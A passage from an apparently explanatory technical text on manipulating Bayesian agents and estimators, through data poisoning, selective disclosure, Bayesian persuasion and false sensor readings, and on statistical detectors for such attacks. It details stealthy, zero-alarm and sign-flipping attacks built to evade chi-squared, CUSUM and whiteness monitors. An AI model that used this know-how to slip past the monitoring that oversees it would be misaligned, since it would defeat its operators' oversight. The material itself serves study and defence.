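The owner of the backup plant wants the battery removed. If the owner can edit the file and deletes three of the successes, the agent sees 9 successes in 17 trials. The posterior mean falls to 10/19, or 0.53, and the agent cancels the contract. Every remaining record is true, and 0.53 would be the right answer if the battery had received only those 17 requests. The posterior standard deviation rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the agent's confidence barely changes.

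Deleting only two successes would leave the mean at exactly 0.55, which is not enough. Adding one extra copy of each of two failures works slightly better, bringing the mean down to 13/24, or about 0.54, but it leaves identical entries in the file that somebody could find.

### Posterior attraction

In posterior attraction, an attacker changes the data to pull an agent's posterior toward a distribution of the attacker's choosing. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, gave each observation xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 adds a copy. The agent then computes the weighted posterior

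p(θ | x, w) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

where θ is the unknown quantity, such as the battery's success rate. The attacker has a budget B for the total number of deletions and extra copies, and a limit L on how often any one record can appear:

∑ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and wᵢ ≤ L

Deleting three successes from the battery's file uses a budget of 3. Carreau and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and that the agent does not suspect an attacker.

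The attacker looks for the weights that minimize KL(target ‖ weighted posterior). A large dataset has too many combinations to try them all, so one method temporarily allows fractional weights, improves them step by step and rounds the result. At each step, the attacker compares how well each record fits the agent's current belief with how well it fits the target, measuring fit by the average of log p(xᵢ | θ) under each distribution. The attacker then raises the weight of records that fit the target better and lowers the weight of those that fit the current belief better. To make the agent infer a lower success rate, for example, the attacker removes successes and repeats failures. The method needs only random samples from the two distributions, so it also works on models with no exact formula for the posterior.

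Carreau and colleagues tried this on data from a microcredit trial with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. In the original data, the posterior mean for the effect on profits was −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. Changing 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, moved the mean to 6.28 and the interval to [0.02, 12.43]. A policymaker could reasonably have rejected an expansion of microcredit based on the first result and approved it based on the second. The sign of the effect was uncertain in the original data, which helps explain why so few changes were enough.

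An attack can also shift one estimate while barely affecting another. In data on 404 houses in Boston, changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room on price from 3.2 to 0.8 but hardly moved the estimate for a house's age, so an analyst who checked the age estimate would have found little wrong. The attack changed similar records when the agent used a different prior, so an attacker facing an agent with plenty of data may not need to know its prior. In simulations, noisy data were easier to attack because they contained more outliers, and removing or repeating an outlier moves the posterior further.

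### From a target distribution to a decision

This method requires an attacker to specify an entire target distribution, including parts that do not matter to them. The plant's owner, for example, only wants the mean below 0.55. With several unknown quantities, the attacker would also have to specify how those quantities vary together.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removed this requirement by replacing the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which can compare two distributions on a few chosen averages (moments) and ignore everything else. The attacker picks averages h₁, h₂ and so on, then minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the agent's averages and the attacker's targets.

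The same method can target a decision, because a Bayesian agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is an average over the posterior. For the battery contract, if the benefit of renewal is proportional to the success rate minus 0.55, the attacker only has to push the average benefit below zero. However, the new problem generally isn't convex, so the search can settle on a suboptimal solution. A better search might therefore find attacks that need fewer deletions than Naveiro and colleagues report.

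They first compared the two kinds of target in a simulated regression with 200 observations and two correlated predictors. The attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0 and could make 100 changes, a deliberately large budget. An attack on that coefficient's average alone succeeded, but it also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that tried to match a full target distribution moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5 but left the second near −0.6. An attacker who expects someone to check the second coefficient may therefore accept a smaller effect on the first.

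In a second experiment, the agent was a regulator studying zinc in soil along the river Meuse. Data from 152 sites linked frequent flooding to higher zinc levels, with a coefficient of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deleted 20 sites, the coefficient fell to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. Only 8 of the deleted sites were among the 20 that most obviously supported the link, so an auditor who looks only for missing records of that kind could overlook much of the attack. Deleting those 20 instead had less effect, leaving a median coefficient of 0.27 and an interval still above zero.

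The last experiment targeted a decision about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. A regulator used measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties to decide whether a new home in Lake County needed work to reduce its radon. The work cost 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing was about 2,188, so the regulator required the work. The attacker, a property developer, could delete homes from the survey except those in Lake County. Deleting 7 homes in five other counties lowered the expected health cost to about 1,976 and reversed the decision. Deleting 6 left the two costs about equal.

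The deletions affected the decision for Lake County because the regulator used a hierarchical model, in which counties share some parameters so that estimates for those with little data also draw on data from the rest. In a simplified breakdown, a lower predicted radon level for Lake County reduced the expected health cost by 173. A smaller estimate of how much homes vary reduced it by another 46, because it implied fewer homes with very high levels. Guarding only Lake County's records would not have prevented this. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was fairly close, so 7 deletions is not typical of the whole state.

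### Bayesian persuasion

Both attacks depend on hiding something from the agent. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a person can steer even a Bayesian who knows exactly how the evidence was produced. In one example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially assigns guilt a probability of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose.

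Without any investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

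After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 0.5. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

The prosecutor cannot get convictions in more than 60% of cases. For a Bayesian who knows how the evidence arises, the posteriors must average to the prior, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Each conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so a conviction rate above 60% would raise the average above 0.3.

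The judge has no false beliefs in this example. Half of the defendants she considers guilty with probability 0.5 are guilty, so a calibration check would show no error. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. An investigation designed for her benefit would have let her decide all 100 correctly.

Persuasion works here because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at a threshold. The prosecutor raises her belief in guilt just to 0.5 in some cases and lets it fall to zero in the others, where she would have acquitted anyway. If her action changed in direct proportion to her belief, these gains and losses would cancel. The island agent's 105 MW rule is also a threshold, so someone who chooses what the agent measures could exploit it without falsifying a reading.

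### Receivers who do not know how the evidence was selected

The 60% limit no longer holds if the prosecutor can conceal results without the judge realizing it. Suppose the prosecutor secretly repeats the investigation whenever the first result clears the defendant, and reports only the second result if it is incriminating. If the two results are independent given guilt or innocence, 33/49 of innocent defendants receive at least one incriminating result. The judge still assigns a 0.5 probability of guilt after such a result, so she convicts about 77 of 100 defendants. The true probability is 0.39, and she now decides only 53 cases correctly.

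If the judge learns of the secret repeats, she lowers her estimate to 0.39 and acquits everyone, so the prosecutor loses the convictions an open investigation would have secured. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this problem for a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more in private. It distinguishes the receiver's true posterior from a "naive belief", which assumes that the sender has disclosed every result.

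A sender can avoid suspicion if the receiver knows how many extra tests are possible. If the maximum is two, for example, the sender can run two uninformative tests and publish both, which proves that nothing is missing. This stops working when the receiver doesn't know the number. Dai and colleagues proved that if the receiver is uncertain enough about it, and the sender could gain by running another test and hiding a bad result, the sender cannot do as well as one who could commit to hiding nothing. Their example is the drug company Merck, which delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

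Real receivers may fall between these two cases. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) draws on experimental work suggesting that people correct for selection, but not enough. An attacker would gain less against such a person than against the naive judge, but more than against the informed one. How language models respond to selected truths is a separate empirical question.

### False precision

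As the water-level example showed, an attacker can also change a decision by altering the agent's trust in the gauge. Combining this with a false reading does more damage, because the estimate moves by the amount the attacker shifted the reading times the gain, which in that example is 4 / (4 + assumed noise variance). The table shows the effect of making the agent believe that the gauge is more accurate.

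| Assumed noise variance | Gain | Shift in the estimate from a false 6 | False amount needed for a shift of 3 | That amount in standard deviations of the innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 3.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Lowering the assumed variance from 12 to 1 more than triples the effect of the same false reading. It also makes a shift of a given size harder to detect with a detector that uses the same variances, as the last column shows. If an agent estimates a sensor's precision from its past accuracy, an attacker who controls the sensor could lower the assumed variance by reporting honestly for a long time before falsifying any readings.

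An attacker who cannot change how much an agent trusts each source can still exploit that trust. In *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015), an adversary adds independent random noise, with limited total power, to several sensors that feed a Kalman filter. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of that power into the sensor with the smallest noise variance, which the filter weights most heavily.

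A falsely precise reading can also make the filter give later readings too little weight. After one reading, the filter's posterior variance is 0.8 if it assumes a noise variance of 1, and 2 if it assumes 4. If the water level does not change, an honest reading from another gauge with a noise variance of 4 then closes only 17% of the gap between the estimate and that reading, instead of 33%. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) describes this as the overconfidence problem in networks whose nodes pass estimates back and forth. An estimate with too small a variance dominates the combined result and hinders later correction.

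Double counting has a similar effect. Suppose the prosecutor loosens the investigation until it incriminates 65% of innocent defendants, then submits each result twice, as if from two separate teams. The judge knows the 65% figure but thinks that two incriminating results would occur for only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 43%, of innocent defendants, so her posterior is again 0.5 and she convicts 76 of 100 defendants. With ten copies, the prosecutor can incriminate 92% of innocent defendants, and the judge convicts 94 of 100. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarizes a general result, published by Levy and colleagues in 2022, that a sender who can send many correlated signals can induce essentially any pattern of beliefs in a receiver who treats them as independent.

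Some attackers may prefer to make an agent less certain, perhaps so that it ignores a source or hands the decision to someone else. In experiments by Carreau and colleagues, this was easier than making the agent more certain. In a simulated regression with 100 observations, 25 changes doubled the standard deviation of the slope, while 35 or more changes meant to reduce it cut it by only about a quarter and also shifted the mean. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found the same asymmetry in an image-classifying neural network. Small alterations easily made the network uncertain about familiar kinds of image, but making it confident about unfamiliar ones took more effort.

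### Modeling how evidence was selected

One could object that the deceived agents were not reasoning correctly, because a thorough Bayesian would also consider why it was seeing this evidence and not something else. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Someone who updates only on "the prize is not behind that door" assigns equal probability to the two unopened doors. But if the host always opens an unpicked door with a goat, choosing at random when there are two, the remaining unpicked door has a 2/3 probability of hiding the prize.

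Grünwald and Halpern solve this by applying Bayes' rule to a larger set of possibilities that includes the host's procedure as well as the prize's location. They warn that the probabilities in this larger set are not always clear. Unlike the contestant, who knows the host's rules, the island agent may not even know whether anybody has edited its file.

If the agent knows that the battery received 20 requests, it knows that 3 of the 20 records are missing. If it also knows that only the plant's owner could have removed them, it can infer that they were successes, and its estimate returns to 0.59. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, gives a general version of this argument. When a receiver knows how much data a sender has and what the sender wants it to believe, attempts to mislead by omission fail. When the amount is unknown, senders with unfavorable evidence can drop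 some of it and look like senders who have less data but better results.

The battery's file shows how much the agent then depends on its prior suspicion. Suppose the agent considers two possibilities. In the first, there were 17 requests and the file is complete. In the second, there were 20 and the owner deleted three successes. Under a uniform prior on the success rate, the probability of the file is 1/18 in the first case and 1/21 in the second. An agent that begins with a 50% suspicion of tampering ends with 46%, so the file provides very little evidence about whether anyone tampered with it. Averaging over both cases gives a mean success rate of 0.556, and the agent renews the contract. It would cancel if its initial suspicion were below about 40%.

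Suspicion can also lead to mistakes. If the file was complete, the suspicious agent has renewed a contract that it should have canceled. In Gao's model, honest senders with little data are also worse off, because the receiver can't distinguish them from senders who have dropped records. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for updating when the selection procedure is unknown, so that an agent doesn't have to rely on one guess about it.

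Some defenses already build a model of the attacker into Bayesian prediction. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that a mixture model gave more reliable predictions under attack than an undefended baseline. Naveiro and colleagues point out that such defenses deal with inputs altered at prediction time. They suggest extending these defenses to deleted and repeated training data, using their own attacks as the model of the attacker.

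A better model of selection would not help the judge in the original prosecutor example, because hers is already perfect. She would need a different investigation, which requires some control over what evidence people collect. An agent that can order its own measurements, or consult a source with different interests, has more protection than one that only reasons carefully about what it receives. For instance, the battery's operator would want to hide failures but would willingly supply the missing successes. If both parties' records are dated, the agent can merge them and recover all 20 requests, provided the operator and the plant's owner have not agreed on what to leave out.

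## Statistical tests on belief updates and what each one measures

An agent that cannot choose its evidence can still check whether the evidence and its own reaction to it look normal. The tests compute different statistics from the agent's belief updates, so one test may detect an attack that another misses.

The water-level filter is a simple example for working through all the tests. It predicts a level of 50 with a variance of 4, and its gauge has a noise variance of 4, so the innovation has a variance of 8 and the gain is 0.5.

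### The chi-squared test on one innovation

The most common test squares the innovation ν and divides it by its variance S:

z = ν² / S

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the version for several sensors, which also accounts for correlations between the sensors' errors. If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor, and the operator can look up the limit for any false alarm rate. For one gauge, the limit is 3.84 for a 5% rate and 6.63 for a 1% rate. The reading of 56 gives 36/8 = 4.5, so it raises an alarm at the 5% limit but not at the 1% limit.

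The test has no memory of earlier innovations, and squaring removes the current innovation's sign. The lack of memory matters even when an attacker simply lifts the gauge's float and holds it there, because the innovation shrinks as the estimate catches up. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) describes the same pattern in a simulation of a constant offset optimized to avoid detection. The test statistic exceeded its limit when the attack began but quickly fell back and stayed below it, so an operator who dismisses the first alarm may not get another.

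### Bayesian surprise and model evidence

Bayesian surprise measures the change in the belief instead of the error in the prediction. It is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, which for the reading of 56 is

½ × [ln(4/2) + 2/4 + 3²/4 − 1] = 1.22 nats

where 4 and 2 are the variances before and after the reading, 3 is the shift in the estimate, and a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

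A detector can also use the model evidence, p(o). Its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), is the Shannon surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Here it is 4.21 nats. When an agent's belief is the exact posterior, its variational free energy equals the Shannon surprise. Of the 4.21 nats, 1.22 are the Bayesian surprise and the other 2.99 reflect how poorly the new belief fits the reading. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the Bayesian surprise, which gives 2.40 nats for this update, and adds the result to the Shannon surprise.

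Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 measures of surprise and called two of them indistinguishable if one always rises with the other. In the steady filter, the Bayesian surprise is 0.10 + z/4 and the Shannon surprise is 1.96 + z/2. Both rise with z, so tests on either one raise the same alarms as the chi-squared test when all three are set to the same false alarm rate. Adding Bayesian surprise to a chi-squared test would therefore not detect any more anomalies in this filter.

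The measures give different results when the agent's confidence changes. The table applies the steady filter's 5% limits to a new filter that has little information (predicted variance 96) and to a very confident one (predicted variance 0.04). Both predict 50 and use the same gauge.

| Filter and reading | z (limit 3.84) | Bayesian surprise (limit 1.06) | Shannon surprise (limit 3.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
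| Steady filter, 56 | 4.5 | 1.22 | 4.21 |
| New filter, 62 | 1.4 | 1.82 | 3.94 |
| Confident filter, 59 | 20 | 0.10 | 11.6 |

The new filter's reading is ordinary, since 23% of honest readings would be at least that far from its prediction. Its large update is legitimate because the filter is still very uncertain, but both surprise measures flag it. The confident filter's reading is extremely improbable but barely changes the belief, so Bayesian surprise does not flag it.

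*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes both weaknesses. As data accumulate, an agent becomes "stubborn", and its Bayesian surprise can stay low even after a rare but important observation. Shannon surprise is high for every throw at a dartboard on which all spots are equally likely, although nobody learns anything from the throws. An operator can reduce both problems by setting a separate limit for each level of confidence. Bayesian surprise is also useful for ranking alarms because, unlike a test of improbability, it measures how much an observation affected the agent.

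### A slow drift

An attacker who knows the gain can keep the average innovation at 1. The estimate follows the false readings, so the attacker has to add 1 to the first reading, 1.5 to the second, 2 to the third, and so on. Each step pushes the estimate up by 0.5 on average. If the true level stays at 50, the average estimate passes 52 on the fifth step, which opens the gate, and after 20 steps it is 10 units too high.

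The attack moves the belief far from the truth through small updates that each look normal. With the alarm limit set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack raises the chance of an alarm on any one step to only about 6.4%. Over 50 readings, the operator would expect 3.2 alarms instead of 2.5, a difference too small to notice.

Averaging the innovations makes the attack visible because it cancels the noise and leaves the steady push. The average of 50 innovations has a standard deviation of √(8/50) = 0.4, so an average of 1 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A test on this average with a 5% false alarm rate catches the attack 71% of the time, but by then the estimate is about 25 units too high.

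A gentler attack does more damage before this method detects it. If the attacker holds the average innovation at 0.5, the operator needs 200 readings to reach the same 2.5 standard deviations, and by then the estimate has moved 50 units. A limit on plausible water levels might stop the attack sooner.

The drift can continue indefinitely because the filter assumes that the level has no normal value to return to. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for vehicles, where the accumulated error can be arbitrarily large even if the innovations look normal at every step. If the level instead moved a tenth of the way back to a known normal value at each step, and the gain were still 0.5, the error from the same attack would settle at about 5.

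### Windows and cumulative sums

A windowed chi-squared test adds up the last ℓ values of z. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows that this sum also follows a chi-squared distribution, with ℓ degrees of freedom per sensor, so its limit can be looked up in the same way. For 50 readings from one gauge, the 5% limit is 67.5.

The windowed test catches the slow drift only about 16% of the time, compared with 71% for the plain average. It squares each innovation before adding them up, which removes the signs that show they lean in the same direction. The windowed test is better suited to an attack that makes the readings more erratic, which the average would miss.

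The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test doesn't need a fixed window. Murguia and Ruths define it as

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

and raise an alarm when C passes a limit, after which it restarts from zero. The constant b has to exceed the average of z, which is 1 for a single gauge, or the sum would grow until it raised a false alarm. The operator then chooses the limit from the average run length, the average number of readings between false alarms. A false alarm rate of 1%, for instance, corresponds to a run length of 100. There is no exact formula for the run length, so Murguia and Ruths approximate it numerically.

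The choice of b creates a blind spot. The slow drift raises the average of z only from 1 to 1.125, so with b at 1.5 the sum keeps falling back to zero. A CUSUM test on the innovation itself keeps the sign and works better:

Gₖ = max(0, Gₖ₋₁ + νₖ − 0.5)

With a limit of 30 and one reading per hour, this version raises a false alarm about once every 40 days. It detects the drift after about 50 readings on average. The operator needs a second sum to detect drifts in the other direction.

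Smoothing the innovations is another way to accumulate evidence. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, pass them through a low-pass filter before applying a chi-squared test. The filter removes rapid fluctuations, which reduces the noise and makes slow anomalies stand out. However, an attacker can exploit the filter by making false readings alternate quickly between high and low, because it removes most of that alternation too.

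### Attacks that raise no extra alarms

In the slow drift, the attacker adds to readings without seeing them. Murguia and Ruths consider a stronger attacker, who reads the gauge, knows the filter and the test, and can replace each reading. This attacker can cancel the noise and hold the innovation just inside the limit. They call this a zero-alarm attack. The table shows how fast the attack moves the belief in the water-level example.

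| Test | Largest innovation the attacker can sustain | Shift in the estimate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, limit 3.84 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| CUSUM on z, b = 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Sum of 50 values of z, limit 67.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| CUSUM on z, b = 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The tests with memory restrict this attacker more, as Murguia and Ruths, and Tunga and colleagues, also found, but they still allow a single large change to the estimate. An attacker who keeps 49 of the 50 innovations in a window at zero can set the remaining one to 23, which shifts the estimate by 11.6 at once without raising an alarm in the windowed test. Running the single-step test alongside the windowed one detects this change.

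A long period without alarms can also be a warning sign. A single-step test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one alarm in 100 normal readings, so an operator could treat the absence of alarms as suspicious. Hashemi and colleagues describe hidden attacks that avoid this by reproducing the normal alarm rate. With hourly readings, the attacker can trigger about one alarm per day without exceeding that rate, and the false reading that triggers it can be as large as the attacker likes. Tunga and colleagues note that such attacks can cause unlimited errors unless the operator adds another check, such as discarding any reading that raises an alarm.

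### Tests of sequence

The chi-squared tests, windowed or not, and the CUSUM test on z all depend only on the sizes of the innovations. Whiteness tests look at their signs and order as well. In a correctly tuned Kalman filter, innovations at different times are uncorrelated, which engineers call white. The simplest whiteness test estimates the correlation between each innovation and the next:

r₁ = ∑ νₖνₖ₊₁ / ∑ νₖ²

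The lag-1 correlation test raises an alarm if the correlation r₁ is too far from zero. With n normal readings and Gaussian noise, r₁ has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The Ljung–Box test combines the correlations at several time lags into one statistic, n(n + 2) ∑ r_ℓ² / (n − ℓ), and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per lag.

The r₁ test detects the slow drift little better than the single-step test does. Under the drift, the expected value of r₁ is only 1/9, and with 50 readings the test raises an alarm about 13% of the time. Many versions of the test first subtract the average innovation, which removes the constant push.

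Whiteness tests are more relevant to an attack studied in *When Stealth Requires Memory* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026). A sensor runs its own filter and sends its innovations to a remote estimator, and an attacker on the link reverses the sign of some of them. If the attacker changes an innovation of 6 to −6, the remote estimate moves to 47 instead of 53. But z is still 4.5 and the Bayesian surprise is still 1.22, so no test of an innovation's size can detect the change.

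Whiteness tests also miss the attack if the noise is Gaussian and the attacker chooses which innovations to flip by their size alone. The signs of Gaussian innovations are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so flipping some of them produces an equally likely sequence. With other kinds of noise, innovations can be uncorrelated without being independent. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) explains that their signs and sizes may then be linked, and flipping signs can disturb this link and create correlation.

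The attacker does the most damage by flipping the largest innovations, which is also where the link tends to be strongest. In simulations with occasional large sensor errors, ud din and colleagues let the attacker flip 2% of transmissions. A whiteness test on 5,000 innovations, with a 1% false alarm rate, detected this attack every time. With Gaussian noise, the test raised hardly more alarms than it would without an attack.

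Correlation between neighboring innovations comes only from pairs in which the attacker flips one and not the other. An improved attack with memory reduces the number of such pairs by lowering its size threshold after each flip, so that flips come in runs. With the 2% budget, the detection rate fell to 1.4%. Across all budgets tested, the attack kept 80–96% of its damage while cutting the detection rate by a factor of 2.3 to 71. On recordings from a real truck, which were too short to measure detection rates, the same method reduced the correlation by a factor of up to 4.4.

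A whiteness test is therefore worth adding to a test of update size, though mainly to catch attackers who have not planned for it. A digital signature on each transmission would prevent sign flipping altogether.

Neither type of test can detect some attacks. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) proves that innovations keep their normal form when an attack's expected effect on the system cancels its effect on the observations. For example, an attacker could release water upstream to raise a river's level by 5 while lowering the gauge's readings by 5, so the filter would receive normal readings as the water rose.

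### Belief movement and uncertainty

Most of these tests need a model of how the evidence arises. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed one that needs only the agent's stated probabilities. If π is the probability of some event, they define

movement = ∑ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

For a Bayesian whose prior and model are correct, the expected movement of its beliefs equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty. An agent that keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain is probably making a mistake, and so is one that becomes certain with too little movement.

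Suppose the agent's belief that the sluice gate is blocked starts at 10%, rises to 64% if the warning lamp lights and falls to 2.3% if it doesn't. When the lamp lights, movement is 0.29 and uncertainty increases from 0.09 to 0.23. But the lamp lights only 12.5% of the time, and movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.042 over the two outcomes. Since little can be learned from a single update, the test averages movement minus uncertainty reduction over many updates and checks whether the result is too far from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3.

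The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example shows what the test can and cannot detect. When the investigation is open, the judge's expected movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.06, so the test detects nothing, even though the prosecutor has steered her. When the prosecutor secretly repeats investigations, movement averages 0.051 but uncertainty falls by only 0.017 on average. About 60 cases would usually be enough to detect this difference, even if nobody knew how the prosecutor obtained the evidence.

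An agent that ignores evidence can pass the test, and so can one whose beliefs would be correct for a different source of evidence, unless the tester later adds the true outcome. Updates that start from a belief of exactly 50% contribute zero on average, so the test can't flag them, even if the belief always moves in the same direction. A steady series of tiny moves is hard to judge, because an honest agent can produce one when an expected event keeps failing to happen.

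The belief-movement test needs more than a best guess, such as a water level, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of best guesses can be likely for some Bayesian. If the agent also reports its variance, the expected squared movement in the estimate should equal the expected reduction in variance. In the filter, each correction reduces the variance by 2, and the expected squared movement is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Dividing the actual squared movement by 2 gives exactly z, so for this filter the test is equivalent to the windowed chi-squared test and just as weak against the slow drift. The equality also holds when uncertainty is measured by entropy instead of variance and movement by Bayesian surprise, which averages 0.35 nats per correction, the same as the fall in entropy.

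Honest forecasters can fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. An algorithm that predicted baseball games showed slightly too little movement. To detect attacks, an operator therefore needs to know the agent's normal score, which may differ from the theoretical value of zero.

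### When the generative model is wrong

The false alarm rates of the other tests also depend on the agent's model. The next table shows how wrong assumptions about noise in the filter affect the single-step test, with its limit still at 3.84.

| True conditions | Variance of the innovation | Actual false alarm rate | Correlation between neighboring innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the filter assumes | 8 | 5% | 0 |
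| Gauge noise variance is 12, not 4 | 18.7 | 20% | −0.14 |
| Process noise variance is 8, not 2 | 16 | 17% | +0.25 |

The two mistakes cause similar numbers of false alarms but opposite correlations between successive innovations. If the gauge is noisier than modeled, each reading pulls the estimate too far, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. If the river changes faster than modeled, the estimate lags behind and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. A whiteness test can therefore help an engineer repair the model, even if there is no attacker.

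The false alarm rate depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a limit based on Gaussian noise can produce many more false alarms than planned. The paper proposes a limit equal to the number of sensors divided by the desired false alarm rate, which guarantees that rate for any noise distribution with the assumed variance.

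For one gauge and a false-alarm rate of 5%, their limit is 20 instead of 3.84. The higher limit lets a zero-alarm attacker sustain an innovation of 12.6 and move the estimate by 6.3 per step, more than twice as fast as before. If the noise is in fact Gaussian, the test raises a false alarm only about 8 times in a million readings, and the operator has given up a lot of sensitivity for a guarantee that was not needed. Setting the limit from a long record of innovations during normal operation is often a better compromise, provided that the attacker had no influence on the record.

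### Real changes and volatile conditions

The simple filter assumes that the water level changes gradually. If operators upstream sometimes release water, a change-point model is more realistic. It gives each step a small probability p of an abrupt change, after which the old belief no longer applies. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the correct response depends on the Bayes factor surprise:

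B = p(o | change) / p(o | no change)

The probability that a change has occurred is pB / (1 − p + pB). The agent gives this weight to a belief that starts afresh from a broad prior, and the remaining weight to one that combines the reading with its old belief.

Suppose a release happens on 1% of steps and makes levels around 50 likely, with a variance of 96.

| Reading | Bayes factor surprise | Probability of a change | New estimate | Estimate from the simple filter |
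|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 2.2 | 2% | 53.1 | 53 |
| 62 | about 1,100 | 92% | 61.1 | 56 |

This model adapts quickly to real changes, but it also makes large false readings more effective. An attacker who adds 12 to one reading shifts the estimate by 11 instead of 6, because the agent gives its earlier beliefs much less weight after a surprising reading.

The agent could add tampering to its model as a third possibility. Suppose it thinks tampering happens on 0.1% of steps and could produce the same range of readings as a release. A release is then ten times as likely as tampering, and no reading changes that ratio. A physical limit could help separate the two. If a release can raise the level by at most 3 per hour, a jump of 12 must have another cause, although an attacker who knows this will keep the false increases below 3. When the limit doesn't help, the agent again needs an independent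 source, such as a log of upstream releases.

An agent can also wait for more data after a surprising observation. The method of Wang and colleagues can split the agent's model in two, one based on the old data and one on the new. It keeps both until a later observation is surprising under one of them, then drops that one. The method requires at least two new observations because a single one could be either informative or mistaken. They tested it on a changing map of simulated pollution, without an attacker. A consistent stream of false readings could cause the method to keep the new model and drop the old one.

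A volatility model handles changing conditions differently, by estimating how much the level varies from step to step and adjusting the process noise. An attacker can exploit this by making the readings jump around for a while, which may cause the agent to raise its estimate of the process noise from 2 to 8. The gain then rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the innovation's expected variance rises from 8 to 14.9. A false innovation of 6 now moves the estimate by 4.4 instead of 3, while z falls from 4.5 to 2.4 and no longer raises an alarm. An engineer can limit this by capping the process noise at the highest value in a trusted historical record, but the agent will then respond more slowly if the river becomes more volatile than that record shows.

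## Mathematical limits on detecting an attack

Grid operators estimate the state of a power network from many meters and look for bad readings by checking whether the meters agree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can shift the estimate by any amount without affecting this check. Later researchers asked more broadly whether some attacks escape every possible test.

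### False data injection

Suppose two gauges measure the same water level and read 49 and 51. The best estimate is 50, and the gauges differ from it by −1 and +1. If an attacker adds 5 to the second gauge, the estimate becomes 52.5 and the differences grow to −3.5 and +3.5. If the attacker adds 5 to both gauges, the estimate becomes 55, which is 5 too high, but the differences are −1 and +1, the same as before the attack.

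The general version uses the model

z = Hx + e

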